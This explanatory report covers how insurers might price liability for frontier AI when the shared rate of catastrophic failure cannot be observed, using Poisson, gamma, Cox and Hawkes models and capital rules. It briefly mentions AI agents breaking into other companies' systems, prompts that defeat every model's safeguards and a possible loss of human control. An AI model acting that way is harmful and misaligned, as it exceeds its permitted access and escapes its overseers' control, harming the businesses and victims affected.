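# Pricing liability for frontier AI when the rate of catastrophic failure is unknown

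## What has to be priced, and why the failure rate cannot be observed

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Businesses rent these models and build them into customer service, software, finance and medicine. Increasingly, they run the models as agents, which pursue a goal by placing orders, moving money or changing code with little human oversight. When one of these systems harms somebody, a court may order a company to pay damages. Pricing AI liability means working out what another party should charge to take on that risk.

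Much of this is familiar to insurers, because most mishaps affect one firm at a time. But a defect in a model that thousands of firms use can cause failures at all of them at once. Such a failure is called a common-cause event, and it counts as one event however many deployments it affects. The shared failure rate, λ, is the yearly rate of these events.

Nobody can observe λ, but several parties have to act on an estimate of it. An insurer collects premiums and pays its policyholders' claims. A reinsurer insures the insurers, mostly against very large or simultaneous losses. An investor in a catastrophe bond earns a high coupon and loses the principal if a defined disaster occurs. A lender to an AI company can lose money if damages bankrupt the borrower. A regulator decides how much risk to permit, and may hope to learn something about λ from the prices the others agree on.

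### Who can be liable

The most likely defendants are the developer that trained the model and the business that deployed it. According to Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026), a plaintiff can sue both, and perhaps also a company whose systems an agent broke into; the defendants may then sue one another over how to divide the liability. In the United States, most such claims would allege negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists the usual elements of negligence as a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury.

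According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, American courts had largely yet to address how those elements apply to AI by late 2026, even after a year in which agents from several developers broke into other companies' systems. Negligence requires harm that the defendant could have foreseen, which is hard to prove when a model misbehaves in a way that no model has before. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how much blame the user shares. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants from blaming the technology itself, though they may still argue that others share the responsibility. One large provider's contract makes the business customer "solely responsible"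 for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

European law gives injured individuals a firmer claim but does little for businesses. An EU directive treats software and AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026 as products. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). This excludes much of what a failed model would cost the firms that rely on it. A separate AI Liability Directive never became law, and EU lawmakers are split over reviving it, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Italy has its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026,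 which creates a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets victims sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

For an insurer, unsettled law is a separate risk shared across policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that one appellate ruling can raise the exposure of a whole population of otherwise unrelated policyholders. The study draws on insurers, academics and AI company staff, and its lead author works for a firm that sells AI insurance. It notes that American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed in ways that insurers had not predicted. The premium has to allow for such rulings, but λ should not include them, because a ruling is not a failure of any model.

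### Premium, expected loss and loading

Insurance pricing starts from an identity:

premium = expected loss + loading

Expected loss is the probability-weighted average loss over the period covered. A firm with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year has an expected loss of $10,000. No insurer can charge only that for long, so the price also includes a loading to pay for capital, expenses and uncertainty.

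For AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose a version built from multipliers. They multiply the severity of a loss by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use to get the expected loss. They then adjust for the system's design, the sector, and accumulation risk, which is the risk that one event brings claims on many policies issued by the same insurer. Finally, they divide by one minus the profit margin. If the design and sector factors are 1, the accumulation factor is 1.2 and the margin is 10%, the premium for the firm above is $10,000 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about $13,300, of which $3,300 is loading. Nobody knows how to set the accumulation factor, and Trout and colleagues concede that it is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

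An insurer normally estimates the expected loss from a long record of past claims and keeps the loading modest by holding many independent policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six conditions of insurability to AI, including that the probability and size of losses can be assessed and that losses are independent of one another. The other four are that losses are random, limited in total, insurable at a premium both sides can accept, and free of intentional wrongdoing.

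### A thousand policies, with and without a common model

Suppose two insurance portfolios each contain 1,000 policies, and each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. Claims in the first portfolio are independent, while all the policyholders in the second depend on the same model, so either all of them claim or none do.

| | Independent policies | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
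| Typical year | about 10 claims | no claims |
| Standard deviation of the total | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Bad year | more than 20 claims, under 2 years in 1,000 | 1,000 claims, 1 year in 100 |

At $13,300 a policy, the insurer collects $13.3 million from either portfolio. If the policies are independent, another $6.7 million of capital is enough to pay 20 claims, and years with more claims than that are very rare. If the policies share a model, a failure produces 1,000 claims. The premiums cover 13 of them, and the insurer needs another $987 million to pay the rest. The expected loss is the same for both portfolios, so the entire difference in price must come from the loading.

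In the independent portfolio, low losses on some policies offset high losses on others, so the fluctuation in the average loss per policy shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, here by a factor of about 32. In the shared portfolio, all the policies incur losses together, so adding more does not reduce the fluctuation. Another thousand policies on the same model would double both the premiums collected and the total loss in a disaster.

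Real portfolios fall in between, and even a little dependence does a lot of damage. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, n the number of policies and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.05 and 1,000 policies, the total loss has a standard deviation of about $22 million, seven times that of the independent portfolio. The insurer is only as diversified as it would be with about 20 independent policies. Selling more policies hardly helps, because the term ρ does not shrink as n grows.

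Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion qualitatively. They apply their six conditions to dependence on one foundation model (the general-purpose model on which other products run) and find that the randomness condition is met but the independence condition fails completely. The possible loss has no clear ceiling, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than any buyer would pay.

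### Why nobody can observe λ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, according to a figure used by Trout and colleagues. The figure measures deployments rather than insured losses, so a particular insurer may be more or less exposed. Two industry practices reduce the risk from this concentration. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a rival's model on standby. A standby protects well against an outage. It protects less well when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, because a firm switches supplier only once it notices something wrong. Trout and colleagues describe this kind of failure as common in agents.

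Concentration also leaves the insurer with little evidence. A thousand independent policies yield a thousand observations a year. If the true yearly chance of a claim is 1%, about ten claims arrive in the first year, enough to tell 1% from 5%. If all thousand policies cover one model, the insurer gets only one observation a year. The probability of a year without a disaster is 99.9% if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, 99% if it is 1%, and 95% if it is 5%, so a quiet year barely helps the insurer distinguish a tolerable risk from a ruinous one. Since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, three providers have accumulated roughly a dozen provider-years between them. Even these are not fully independent, because providers share some weaknesses, such as a prompt that defeats every model's safeguards or a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use.

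According to Trout and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated such cross-provider attacks only as proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss. The record therefore contains no undisputed catastrophe. Smaller losses are also hard to observe. Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any AI insurance product, and two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been writing such cover for less than two policy years. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor price AI losses. Insurers may record a claim under one of these policies as a cyber incident or a professional error.

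Collecting claims for longer does not solve this as it would for fire or car accidents. Providers replace their models every few months, and the length of task that an agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months. Claims collected in 2025 describe products that many customers no longer use and that did smaller jobs than their successors do. λ is therefore changing, and it could be rising or falling. Trout and colleagues think people underrate one advantage of fast replacement, which is that a hidden defect has less time to cause harm than a toxic chemical that stays in use for decades.

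Insurers have sometimes made reasonable estimates of risk from a limited record. In the early decades of commercial nuclear power, they estimated roughly one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government study of the time estimated one per 20,000. A later review found that the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude. This precedent is only partly encouraging for frontier AI, because the insurers' engineers could inspect each nuclear plant, and its design would stay in use for many years.

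### Three sizes of loss

What λ is worth in money depends on the size of the event, and the payer changes with it.

Ordinary losses strike insured firms independently of one another. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honour it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in an AI search feature, which the company blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Insurers can learn to price such losses as they price other professional mistakes, because new, largely unrelated cases keep arriving. But a modest claim can also be part of a common-cause event, in which the same defect produces a thousand others, and insurers cannot tell this from the claim's size.

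Insurable catastrophes, as the industry uses the term, start at some hundreds of millions of dollars in losses from one event. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion. They compare such events to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world and caused American losses estimated in the tens of billions. Elsewhere in the same study, they put the upper limit at the low tens of billions, which they expect to strain private capacity but not exceed it. Insurers today mostly keep their exposure well below either figure through exclusions and low policy limits. λ matters most to the price in this middle range, because private payers could bear the loss if they knew how often to expect it.

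The largest harms would exceed what any private payer could cover. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion, both in 2026 dollars. The feared equivalents for AI include a biological attack planned with a model's help and the loss of human control over an advanced system. A developer that owed damages on this scale would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay its full liability. Its insurers would pay only up to their policy limits, and its lenders could lose only what they had lent. The remaining losses would fall on the victims or on a public backstop, which is a government promise to pay losses above a set amount. None of the private parties has a reason to charge for those remaining losses, however likely they think the disaster is.

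## Theory: estimating a shared failure rate from very few events

An insurer that wants to estimate λ needs a model of how common-cause events arrive. The simplest is the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur at a constant average rate and that an event in one period does not change the chance of an event in another. The probability of exactly k events in T years is then

P(k events) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k ÷ k!

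where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). If λ is 2% a year, for example, a period of four years has a 92.3% chance of no event, a 7.4% chance of one and a 0.3% chance of two or more.

ChatGPT launched roughly four years ago, and no undisputed catastrophe has occurred since. The insurer's only data are therefore T = 4 years of observation and k = 0 catastrophes.

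### What four clean years rule out

The usual estimate of a Poisson rate is the number of events divided by the number of years. After four clean years this gives zero, which is no basis for a premium. It is more useful to ask how high λ could be before a clean record becomes surprising. The probability of no events in T years is e^(−λT), and this falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So

95% upper bound on λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

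After four years without an event, the upper bound on λ is 0.75 events a year. If λ were higher, the chance of seeing no events in that time would be less than 5%.

The bound requires no judgement beyond the Poisson assumptions, but it excludes very little, since a rate of 0.75 a year means an average of three catastrophes every four years. The insurer would need 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1% a year.

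Counting each provider separately does not lower the bound on an insurer's total rate. Three providers over four years make 12 provider-years, so the bound is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25 events per provider per year. But an insurer whose customers use all three has to add the three rates, which brings the total back to 0.75 events per year.

### Starting from a prior

To get a usable number, the insurer needs evidence from outside the record, such as model tests, near misses and losses from comparable technologies. It summarises this evidence in a prior, which is its probability distribution for λ before it considers the record. To get the posterior, it multiplies the prior probability of each possible λ by the probability of the record under that λ, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

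The arithmetic is easiest if the prior is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a ÷ b and its standard deviation is √a ÷ b. As a function of λ, the Poisson probability of k events in T years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The insurer's new estimate is therefore

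posterior mean = (a + k) ÷ (b + T)

In effect, the prior is an imaginary record of a events in b years, and the insurer adds the real record to it.

A prior with a = 0.5 and b = 25 is equivalent to half an event in 25 years, and its mean is 2% a year. The 2% is assumed for illustration, since nobody has established the true rate. Four years without an event would lower the estimate to 0.5 ÷ 29, or 1.7%. One event in those four years would instead raise it to 1.5 ÷ 29, or 5.2%.

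The same formula is a weighted average of the prior mean and the rate in the record, k ÷ T. The weight on the record is T ÷ (b + T), which actuaries call its credibility. Four years of data have a credibility of 4 ÷ 29, or 14%. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, Gomes (2026) also suggests pairing Poisson and gamma distributions for software subscriptions, where thousands of customers add to the record every month.

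The estimate changes so little after four years without an event because the insurer already considered that outcome 93% likely under this prior. It would take 25 years without an event to halve the estimate.

Insurers who start with very different estimates will therefore still disagree widely after a few years. Suppose one insurer starts with a mean of 10% (a = 0.5, b = 5) and another with 0.1% (a = 0.5, b = 500). After four clean years, their estimates are 5.6% and 0.1%. With one event in those four years, they would be 16.7% and 0.3%. The gap narrows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 56 with or without the event. A short clean record is some evidence against a very high rate, but it cannot help the insurers choose between two low ones. In practice, they have to settle most of their disagreement about λ by arguing about the prior.

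### What the jump after an event reveals

A more confident insurer might set a = 5 and b = 250. Its prior mean is also 2%, but the imaginary record behind it is ten times as long.

| | Unsure insurer (a = 0.5, b = 25) | Confident insurer (a = 5, b = 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the record | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| After four clean years | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| After four years with one event | 5.2% | 2.4% |
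| Range with a 90% chance of containing λ, after four clean years | 0.007% to 6.6% | 0.8% to 3.6% |

As long as no event occurs, the two insurers have almost the same estimate, and an outsider who sees only that estimate can hardly tell which insurer is unsure. After an event, the unsure insurer's estimate would be three times what it is after a clean record, while the confident insurer's would be only 1.2 times.

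This relation does not depend on the gamma distribution. When an event occurs, the insurer multiplies the probability of each possible λ by λ itself, because an event is twice as likely at twice the rate. It follows that, for any prior,

estimate just after an event ÷ estimate just before it = 1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²

where the standard deviation and mean describe the insurer's distribution for λ just before the event. For the unsure insurer, the standard deviation is 1.4 times the mean, so the estimate triples. For the confident one it is 0.45 times the mean, so the estimate rises by a fifth. Anyone who knew an insurer's estimates immediately before and after an event could work out how unsure it had been.

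But the size of the jump does not show whether the insurer was right to be confident. An insurer that sets b at 250 is claiming to have as much information as 250 years of observation would provide, about a technology that businesses have used widely for four. It might have good engineering evidence for this, as the nuclear insurers did to some extent. It might also have underestimated its own ignorance, in which case its small reaction would be a second mistake. Premiums are also harder to interpret than estimates, because an insurer that has just paid large claims may raise its loading as well.

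### When the rate itself changes

So far we have assumed that λ is unknown but constant. This is implausible for frontier AI because the models and their uses keep changing. Insurers of natural catastrophes have a similar problem. Dassios and Jang (2003), in *Pricing of catastrophe reinsurance and derivatives using the Cox process*, consider the Poisson model inadequate for catastrophe claims because its rate follows a path fixed in advance. They instead use a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate is random.

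In a Cox process, the rate is itself random and can change over time. Once the rate's path is given, events arrive as in a Poisson process with that changing rate, so the earlier formula still holds if the area under the path replaces λT. The gamma example is the simplest case, in which the rate is constant but unknown.

Dassios and Jang let the rate of claims jump whenever a catastrophe strikes and then decay as insurers settle the claims. They write it as

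rate at time t = λ₀ × e^(−δt) + the sum of yᵢ × e^(−δ(t − sᵢ)) over all past catastrophes

where λ₀ is the starting rate, sᵢ is the date of a catastrophe, yᵢ is the size of the jump it causes and δ is the speed of decay. Their rate counts claims. The equivalent of the shared failure rate in their model is the frequency of the catastrophes behind the claims.

In their numerical example, four catastrophes occur per period on average, each raises the claim rate by an average of 1, and these increases decay at a rate of 0.3. Before any loading, this implies a long-run average of about 13.3 claims per period. The extra randomness raises the standard deviation from 3.7 claims, for a Poisson process with the same average, to 5.0 for the Cox process. A reinsurer that used the Poisson model would get the average right but set aside too little for bad periods.

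Nobody observes the failure rate, so the insurer has to infer its current level from the claims that have arrived. This is called a filtering problem. In *Kalman-Bucy filtering for linear systems driven by the Cox process*, Dassios and Jang approximate the claim process by a Gaussian one, in which quantities follow a bell curve, and then apply a standard filter. The approximation is reasonable when there are many claims, but it would be poor with zero or one. A much simpler filter is enough to show how the inference works.

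Suppose λ is either 1% a year (the low state) or 10% a year (the high state). The high state might be a period when most leading models share an undiscovered flaw. The insurer initially puts a 10% probability on the high state, so its expected rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%.

If an event occurs, the insurer multiplies the probability of each state by that state's failure rate. The low state gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the high state gets 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Dividing both by their total, 1.9, gives probabilities of 47% and 53%. The expected rate is now 0.47 × 1% + 0.53 × 10%, or 5.7%. The estimate triples, as the unsure insurer's did, because the ratio of standard deviation to mean is almost the same in both examples.

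After a clean year, the insurer multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of no event in that state, which is e^(−0.01) in the low state and e^(−0.10) in the high state, then rescales the results to sum to one. Starting again from 10%, the probability of the high state falls only to 9.2%, and the expected rate to 1.8%.

These calculations treat the current state as permanent. To let it change, the insurer adds a chance of switching states each year. Suppose a low state has a 2% chance of turning high and a high state has an 18% chance of turning low, which keeps the high state at 10% of years in the long run. If four years without another event follow an event, the expected rate falls from 5.7% to 3.0%, whereas with permanent states it would fall only to 4.9%. The event loses relevance faster because the conditions that produced it may have ended.

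Clean years lose relevance in the same way. If the state can change, the expected rate never falls below about 1.6%, however many clean years pass, because a new high state may have begun recently. The gamma estimate has no such floor and would fall to 0.4% after 100 clean years. The floor is more believable for a technology that changes as quickly as frontier AI, so an insurer should not keep cutting its estimate merely because the record stays clean.

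The two-state model needs four parameters (two failure rates and two chances of switching) in addition to the starting probability, and a record without events provides little information about any of them. An insurer could therefore justify nearly any floor by choosing different values. The model also leaves out a third state, worse than the other two, which more capable AI systems might bring about.

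### Contagion or a hidden common rate

Events can also cluster because one makes the next more likely. A criminal who gets thousands of AI agents to make fraudulent payments may publish the method, and others may copy it. The usual model for this is the Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process:

rate at time t = μ + the sum of c × e^(−β(t − tᵢ)) over all past events

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the date of a past event, c is how much each event raises the rate, and β is how fast that effect fades. Each event directly causes c ÷ β further events on average. If this number, n, is below 1, the long-run rate is μ ÷ (1 − n). With a background rate of 1% and n = 0.5, the long-run rate is 2%, the same as the prior mean in the running example. However, the events come in clusters of two on average.

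The cyber insurance literature treats contagion and common vulnerabilities as different risks. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) divides cyber risk into idiosyncratic risks, which correspond to ordinary losses, systematic risks, which come from common vulnerabilities, and systemic risks, which come from contagion between connected networks. Confusingly, other researchers use "systemic" for common vulnerabilities. Some models include both mechanisms. For example, *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) combines self-excitation with external shocks.

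The choice of mechanism can change the price. *Arbitrage-free catastrophe reinsurance valuation for compound dynamic contagion claims* (2025) compares a Cox process driven by outside shocks, a Hawkes process, and a "dynamic contagion" process that combines the two. Premiums are significantly higher with self-excitation than in the Cox process. But the paper gets the Cox version by removing the self-exciting jumps and setting one other parameter to zero, while keeping the rest unchanged. Removing the jumps reduces the average number of claims as well as their tendency to cluster, so part of the difference in premiums comes from the lower average. The comparison does not show how much clustering would add to the premium if the average stayed the same.

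With little data, an insurer cannot tell contagion from a hidden common rate. Suppose two catastrophes happen within three months of each other, after years without one. The first may have led to the second, or both may have happened because a dangerous period had already begun. The record contains only one gap between events, and with suitable parameters either model can produce a gap of any length.

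Even a long record of event dates cannot always show whether each event raises the danger or only changes the insurer's estimate of a fixed rate λ. Under the unsure insurer's prior, the estimate of λ after k events in t years is (0.5 + k) ÷ (25 + t). Suppose instead that there is no hidden λ and each event really does increase the danger, so that the actual rate at each moment is (0.5 + k) ÷ (25 + t). Both models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of dates, so an insurer could not tell them apart from the dates alone, however long it watched.

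Most pairs of Hawkes and Cox models differ in the detailed pattern of their events, but an insurer would need many clusters to see the difference. Economists who study corporate defaults have the same difficulty with hidden common factors, even though they have far more events. Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, note that insurance models usually use the Poisson process, partly because incidents in a single portfolio are too rare to calibrate anything more complicated.

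The right response to an event still depends on this distinction. If the danger comes from imitation, providers can reduce it by blocking the method quickly and keeping the details secret. If a flaw in widely used models was already making failures more likely, secrecy does little, and the danger remains until somebody fixes the flaw. To tell which is true, investigators would need evidence about causes, such as logs showing whether the second attacker copied the first. A rise in near misses before the first catastrophe would also point towards a hidden rate, because there was not yet a catastrophe to imitate.

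### Six reports, two causes

All of these calculations depend on k, the number of events, but an insurer receives reports and claims, and several of them may have the same cause. Suppose that the past four years had produced six reports of large losses of equal size. If each had its own cause, k would be 6, and the estimate of λ with the unsure insurer's prior would be 22.4%. If investigators traced them to two causes with three reports each, k would be 2 and the estimate would be 8.6%.

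The lower rate does not mean less risk, because each event is now three times as large. To isolate the effect of grouping, we can ignore the prior and project the simple averages from the record. Six reports in four years average 1.5 a year, whether we count them as 1.5 single-report events a year or as 0.5 events a year with three reports each.

| | Six causes | Two causes, three reports each |
|---|---|---|
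| Events per year | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reports per year | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of reports per year | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Chance of a year without reports | 22% | 61% |
| Chance of a year with six or more | 0.4% | 9% |

With two shared causes, quiet years are nearly three times as common as with separate causes, and very bad years are 20 times as common. This matters especially to a reinsurer that pays only for losses above a threshold. If it pays for every report after the third in a year, it should expect to pay for 0.09 reports a year with separate causes and 0.32 with shared ones.

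Zeller and Scherer prove a general version of this result. They compare two Poisson processes with the same expected total loss, one producing a few large losses and the other many small ones, each a fixed fraction of the size. The expected loss above any threshold is at least as high in the process with few large losses, which actuaries call stop-loss order. Splitting one event into several smaller ones therefore never makes a portfolio look riskier, and usually makes it look safer.

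An insurer can make this mistake without noticing. Cyber insurers often describe a firm's rate of claims as the sum of a rate for incidents that affect only that firm and a rate for each weakness it shares with other firms, such as a common cloud service. To estimate the shared rates, the insurer must know which claims have the same cause. But claims staff are mostly trying to decide whether a policy covers the loss, and they may never enter the cause in the database. If a flaw leads to claims from five firms and the insurer can link only three, it records one event affecting three firms and two unrelated incidents.

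Zeller and Scherer calculate the consequences for a portfolio of ten firms. In their example, events that affect exactly one firm happen once a year on average, as do events that affect exactly two, and so on up to ten. This gives an average of ten events and 55 incidents a year. They vary the probability that the insurer correctly links each firm's incident to a shared event.

| | All incidents linked | Half linked | None linked |
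|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent events per year | 10 | 36.5 | 55 |
| Apparent events per year affecting all ten firms | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Expected incidents per year | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Incidents in a 1-in-200 year | 113 | 90 | 76 |

An insurer that links no incidents prepares for 76 incidents in a 1-in-200 year, when it should prepare for 113. An insurer with a 50% chance of linking each incident still underestimates the rate at which any two particular firms suffer a loss together by a factor of four, because it sees the connection only if it links both incidents.

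Each firm's incident rate stays the same throughout, so the insurer's estimate of the expected loss on each policy is still correct. Its average results also look normal, so nothing in its accounts would prompt it to look for the mistake until a large event occurred.

The figures come from a deliberately simple model with invented rates, so they do not measure the size of the error in any real portfolio. The direction of the error is more certain, because shared events always look smaller and less frequent than they are when incidents are not linked. This holds even if every firm reports every loss, and under-reporting would be an additional problem.

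How easily an insurer can link claims depends on the kind of failure. Zeller and Scherer contrast two groups of flaws in Microsoft software that became known in 2021. Attackers used flaws in Exchange, an email server, against an estimated 60,000 victims within a few months, and the heavy publicity made it relatively easy for insurers to recognise related claims. Flaws in Print Spooler, which manages printing, would be much harder to trace, because an attacker could use them to enter one system and cause the loss later in another. The Stuxnet worm did this in 2010 when it passed through Windows computers to reach industrial controllers.

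An outage at a major AI provider would resemble the Exchange case, since everyone would know when it started and whom it affected. A model that gave subtly wrong answers for months would be closer to the Print Spooler case. A bank might report a bad lending decision and a hospital a billing error, without either knowing that their products ran on the same version of the same model. Silent cover makes a shared cause harder to recognize, because related claims may go to different departments. To count causes correctly, an insurer would have to record the provider, model version and failure date for every claim in which AI played a part, including claims that look too small to matter.

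## Theory: from an uncertain rate to a premium

After four clean years, the unsure insurer from the previous section estimates λ at 1.7% a year. Its premium also depends on how much an event would cost, how much capital it must hold in case one happens, and what investors charge for providing that capital.

### The premium on 10,000 policies

Suppose the insurer sells 10,000 one-year policies to businesses that use frontier models, each with a policy limit of $1 million. In an average year, 1% of policyholders suffer an ordinary loss that uses up the limit. A common-cause event would make 30% of policyholders claim the full limit at once. For simplicity, at most one such event can happen in a year, and its claims add to the ordinary ones. The figures are illustrative because nobody has the records to estimate them.

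Ordinary claims cost $100 million a year on average, and an event would cost $3 billion. The expected loss is therefore

$100 million + 1.7% × $3 billion = $151 million

In most years the insurer pays about $100 million. In a year with an event it must pay $3.1 billion, so it needs capital from the start. Insurers often decide how much capital to hold by choosing an acceptable probability of ruin. In *Ambiguity and insurance*, Dietz and Walker (2016) describe an insurer that maximises expected profit while keeping its probability of ruin within a set limit. Its managers may set that limit, or a regulator may, as under the European Union's Solvency II directive.

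Here, the insurer must be able to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. At a λ of 1.7%, an event happens about once in 59 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss includes one and comes to about $3.1 billion. Premiums already provide for the expected loss. Investors have to supply the rest:

$3.1 billion − $0.151 billion ≈ $2.95 billion

They get this money back after a year without a catastrophe, but they risk losing it, so they want a higher return than a safe asset would pay. If the extra return is 8%, the capital costs $236 million a year.

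| Part of the premium | Whole portfolio | Per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ordinary losses | $100 million | $10,000 |
| Expected losses from common-cause events | $51 million | $5,100 |
| Cost of capital | $236 million | $23,600 |
| Premium | $387 million | $38,700 |

The table leaves out expenses. The capital costs more than four times the expected losses from the events. If the policies covered only ordinary losses, a 1-in-200 year would have about 127 claims instead of the usual 100, and the premium would be about $10,200.

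Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, price liability for AI errors in much the same way. Their premium is the expected payout plus a loading, plus a capital charge on the amount by which extreme losses exceed the expected payout. In their case study of AI-assisted mammography, the developer sets the threshold for how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it. In routine screening, the threshold that maximises accuracy carries 77% more extreme-loss risk than the safest threshold, and in diagnostic use it carries about four times as much. A developer can therefore change the capital charge by moving the threshold, without changing the underlying model.

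The premium in the running example is also equal to

0.92 × expected loss + 0.08 × 1-in-200-year loss

As long as events happen more often than once in 200 years, a change in λ affects only the expected loss. One event in the four-year record would have tripled the insurer's estimate to 5.2% but raised the premium by only a quarter, to about $48,400.

### A lower rate and a different capital rule

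Now suppose the insurer concludes from good engineering evidence that λ is only 0.4%. The expected loss falls to $112 million. Events happen once in 250 years on average, so the 1-in-200-year loss, about $132 million, comes from a bad year for ordinary claims. The insurer needs only $20 million of capital, which costs $1.6 million, and the premium is about $11,400 a policy.

This insurer has satisfied its constraint, but an event would still ruin it. It could pay about 4 cents per dollar of claims.

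An alternative is to hold enough capital for the average loss in the worst 1 in 200 years, which actuaries call tail value at risk. Gomes recommends this measure where losses beyond the percentile are substantial. With λ at 0.4%, events account for four-fifths of those worst years, so the average is

0.8 × $3.1 billion + 0.2 × $0.13 billion ≈ $2.5 billion

After subtracting the expected loss, the insurer needs $2.39 billion of capital, which costs $191 million. The premium is then about $30,300.

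| Estimate of λ | Premium under the percentile rule | Premium under the tail-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | $38,700 | $38,800 |
| 0.4% | $11,400 | $30,300 |

When λ is 1.7%, the rules give the same premium, because the worst 1 in 200 years all contain an event. At 0.4%, switching rules changes the premium by more than the fall in λ from 1.7% to 0.4% does under the tail-average rule. Under the percentile rule, the premium also jumps from roughly $12,000 to roughly $35,000 as the estimate of λ rises past 0.5%, although the expected loss barely changes.

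All of these premiums assume that the insurer has no other business. Dietz and Walker use a more general formula:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × (capital needed with the new policies − capital needed without them)

Suppose the insurer already has a hurricane business with a 1% yearly chance of losing $3 billion, and that hurricanes and AI failures are independent. With λ at 1.7%, both would strike in the same year only about once in 5,900 years, so the same capital can cover either. Adding the AI policies therefore hardly increases the capital the insurer needs, and it could charge as little as about $15,000 a policy without losing money on them. In practice, it would probably charge both groups of customers part of the capital cost. A specialist that sells only AI cover would have to charge its AI customers all of it.

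### When doubt about λ raises the price

For one-year cover of a single event, an insurer has no reason in principle to charge more because it is unsure of λ. Suppose one insurer knows that the probability of an event this year is 1.7%, while another thinks it is either 0.4% or 3.0%, with equal probability. Both face a 1.7% chance of paying, and the payment would be the same.

Froot and Posner (2002), in *The Pricing of Event Risks with Parameter Uncertainty*, consider a bond whose investors earn a coupon unless a disaster occurs. They prove that if the estimate of the disaster's probability is unbiased, the mean, variance and all other moments of the return depend only on the average probability. This is true however much of the bond an investor holds.

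Uncertainty about loss probabilities can matter when an investor holds bonds on several events, because the estimates may all be wrong in the same way. In Froot and Posner's example, an investor holds one bond with a 1% chance of loss and considers buying an equal amount of another. The standard deviation of each estimate is also 1%. If the events are independent but the errors in the estimates are perfectly correlated, the returns have a correlation of 1%, and the investor should ask for about 2 basis points (0.02 percentage points) more. If the events are correlated but the errors are not, uncertainty can lower the required spread by up to 40 basis points, because it adds noise that weakens the correlation between the bonds' returns.

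The effect is larger for frontier AI, though still small for two bonds. The unsure insurer's estimate has a mean of 1.7% and a standard deviation of 2.4%. Using those figures in the same formula, with the same reward above expected loss, gives a correlation of 3.5% and an extra spread of about 7 basis points. The correlation would matter more to a fund with hundreds of such bonds. If every pair had a correlation of 3.5%, the fund could never be more diversified than one with about 28 independent bonds, however many it held.

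Uncertainty about λ also matters if the insurer fixes its price for several years. The table compares an insurer that knows λ with one that is unsure of it but has the same average estimate. It uses the unrounded estimate, 0.5 ÷ 29, and allows more than one event.

| Over the next five years | λ known | λ uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of events | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Chance of at least one event | 8.3% | 7.6% |
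| Chance of two or more events | 0.35% | 0.85% |

Both a quiet period and a cluster of events are more likely when λ is uncertain than when it is known, so five-year cover that pays only for the first event should be slightly cheaper. Acharya, Johnson and colleagues (2024) find something similar in a model of a whole economy, where people who cannot observe the rate of disasters pay less to insure against the next one. Cover that begins with the second event, one kind of high layer, has more than twice the expected cost it would have if λ were known.

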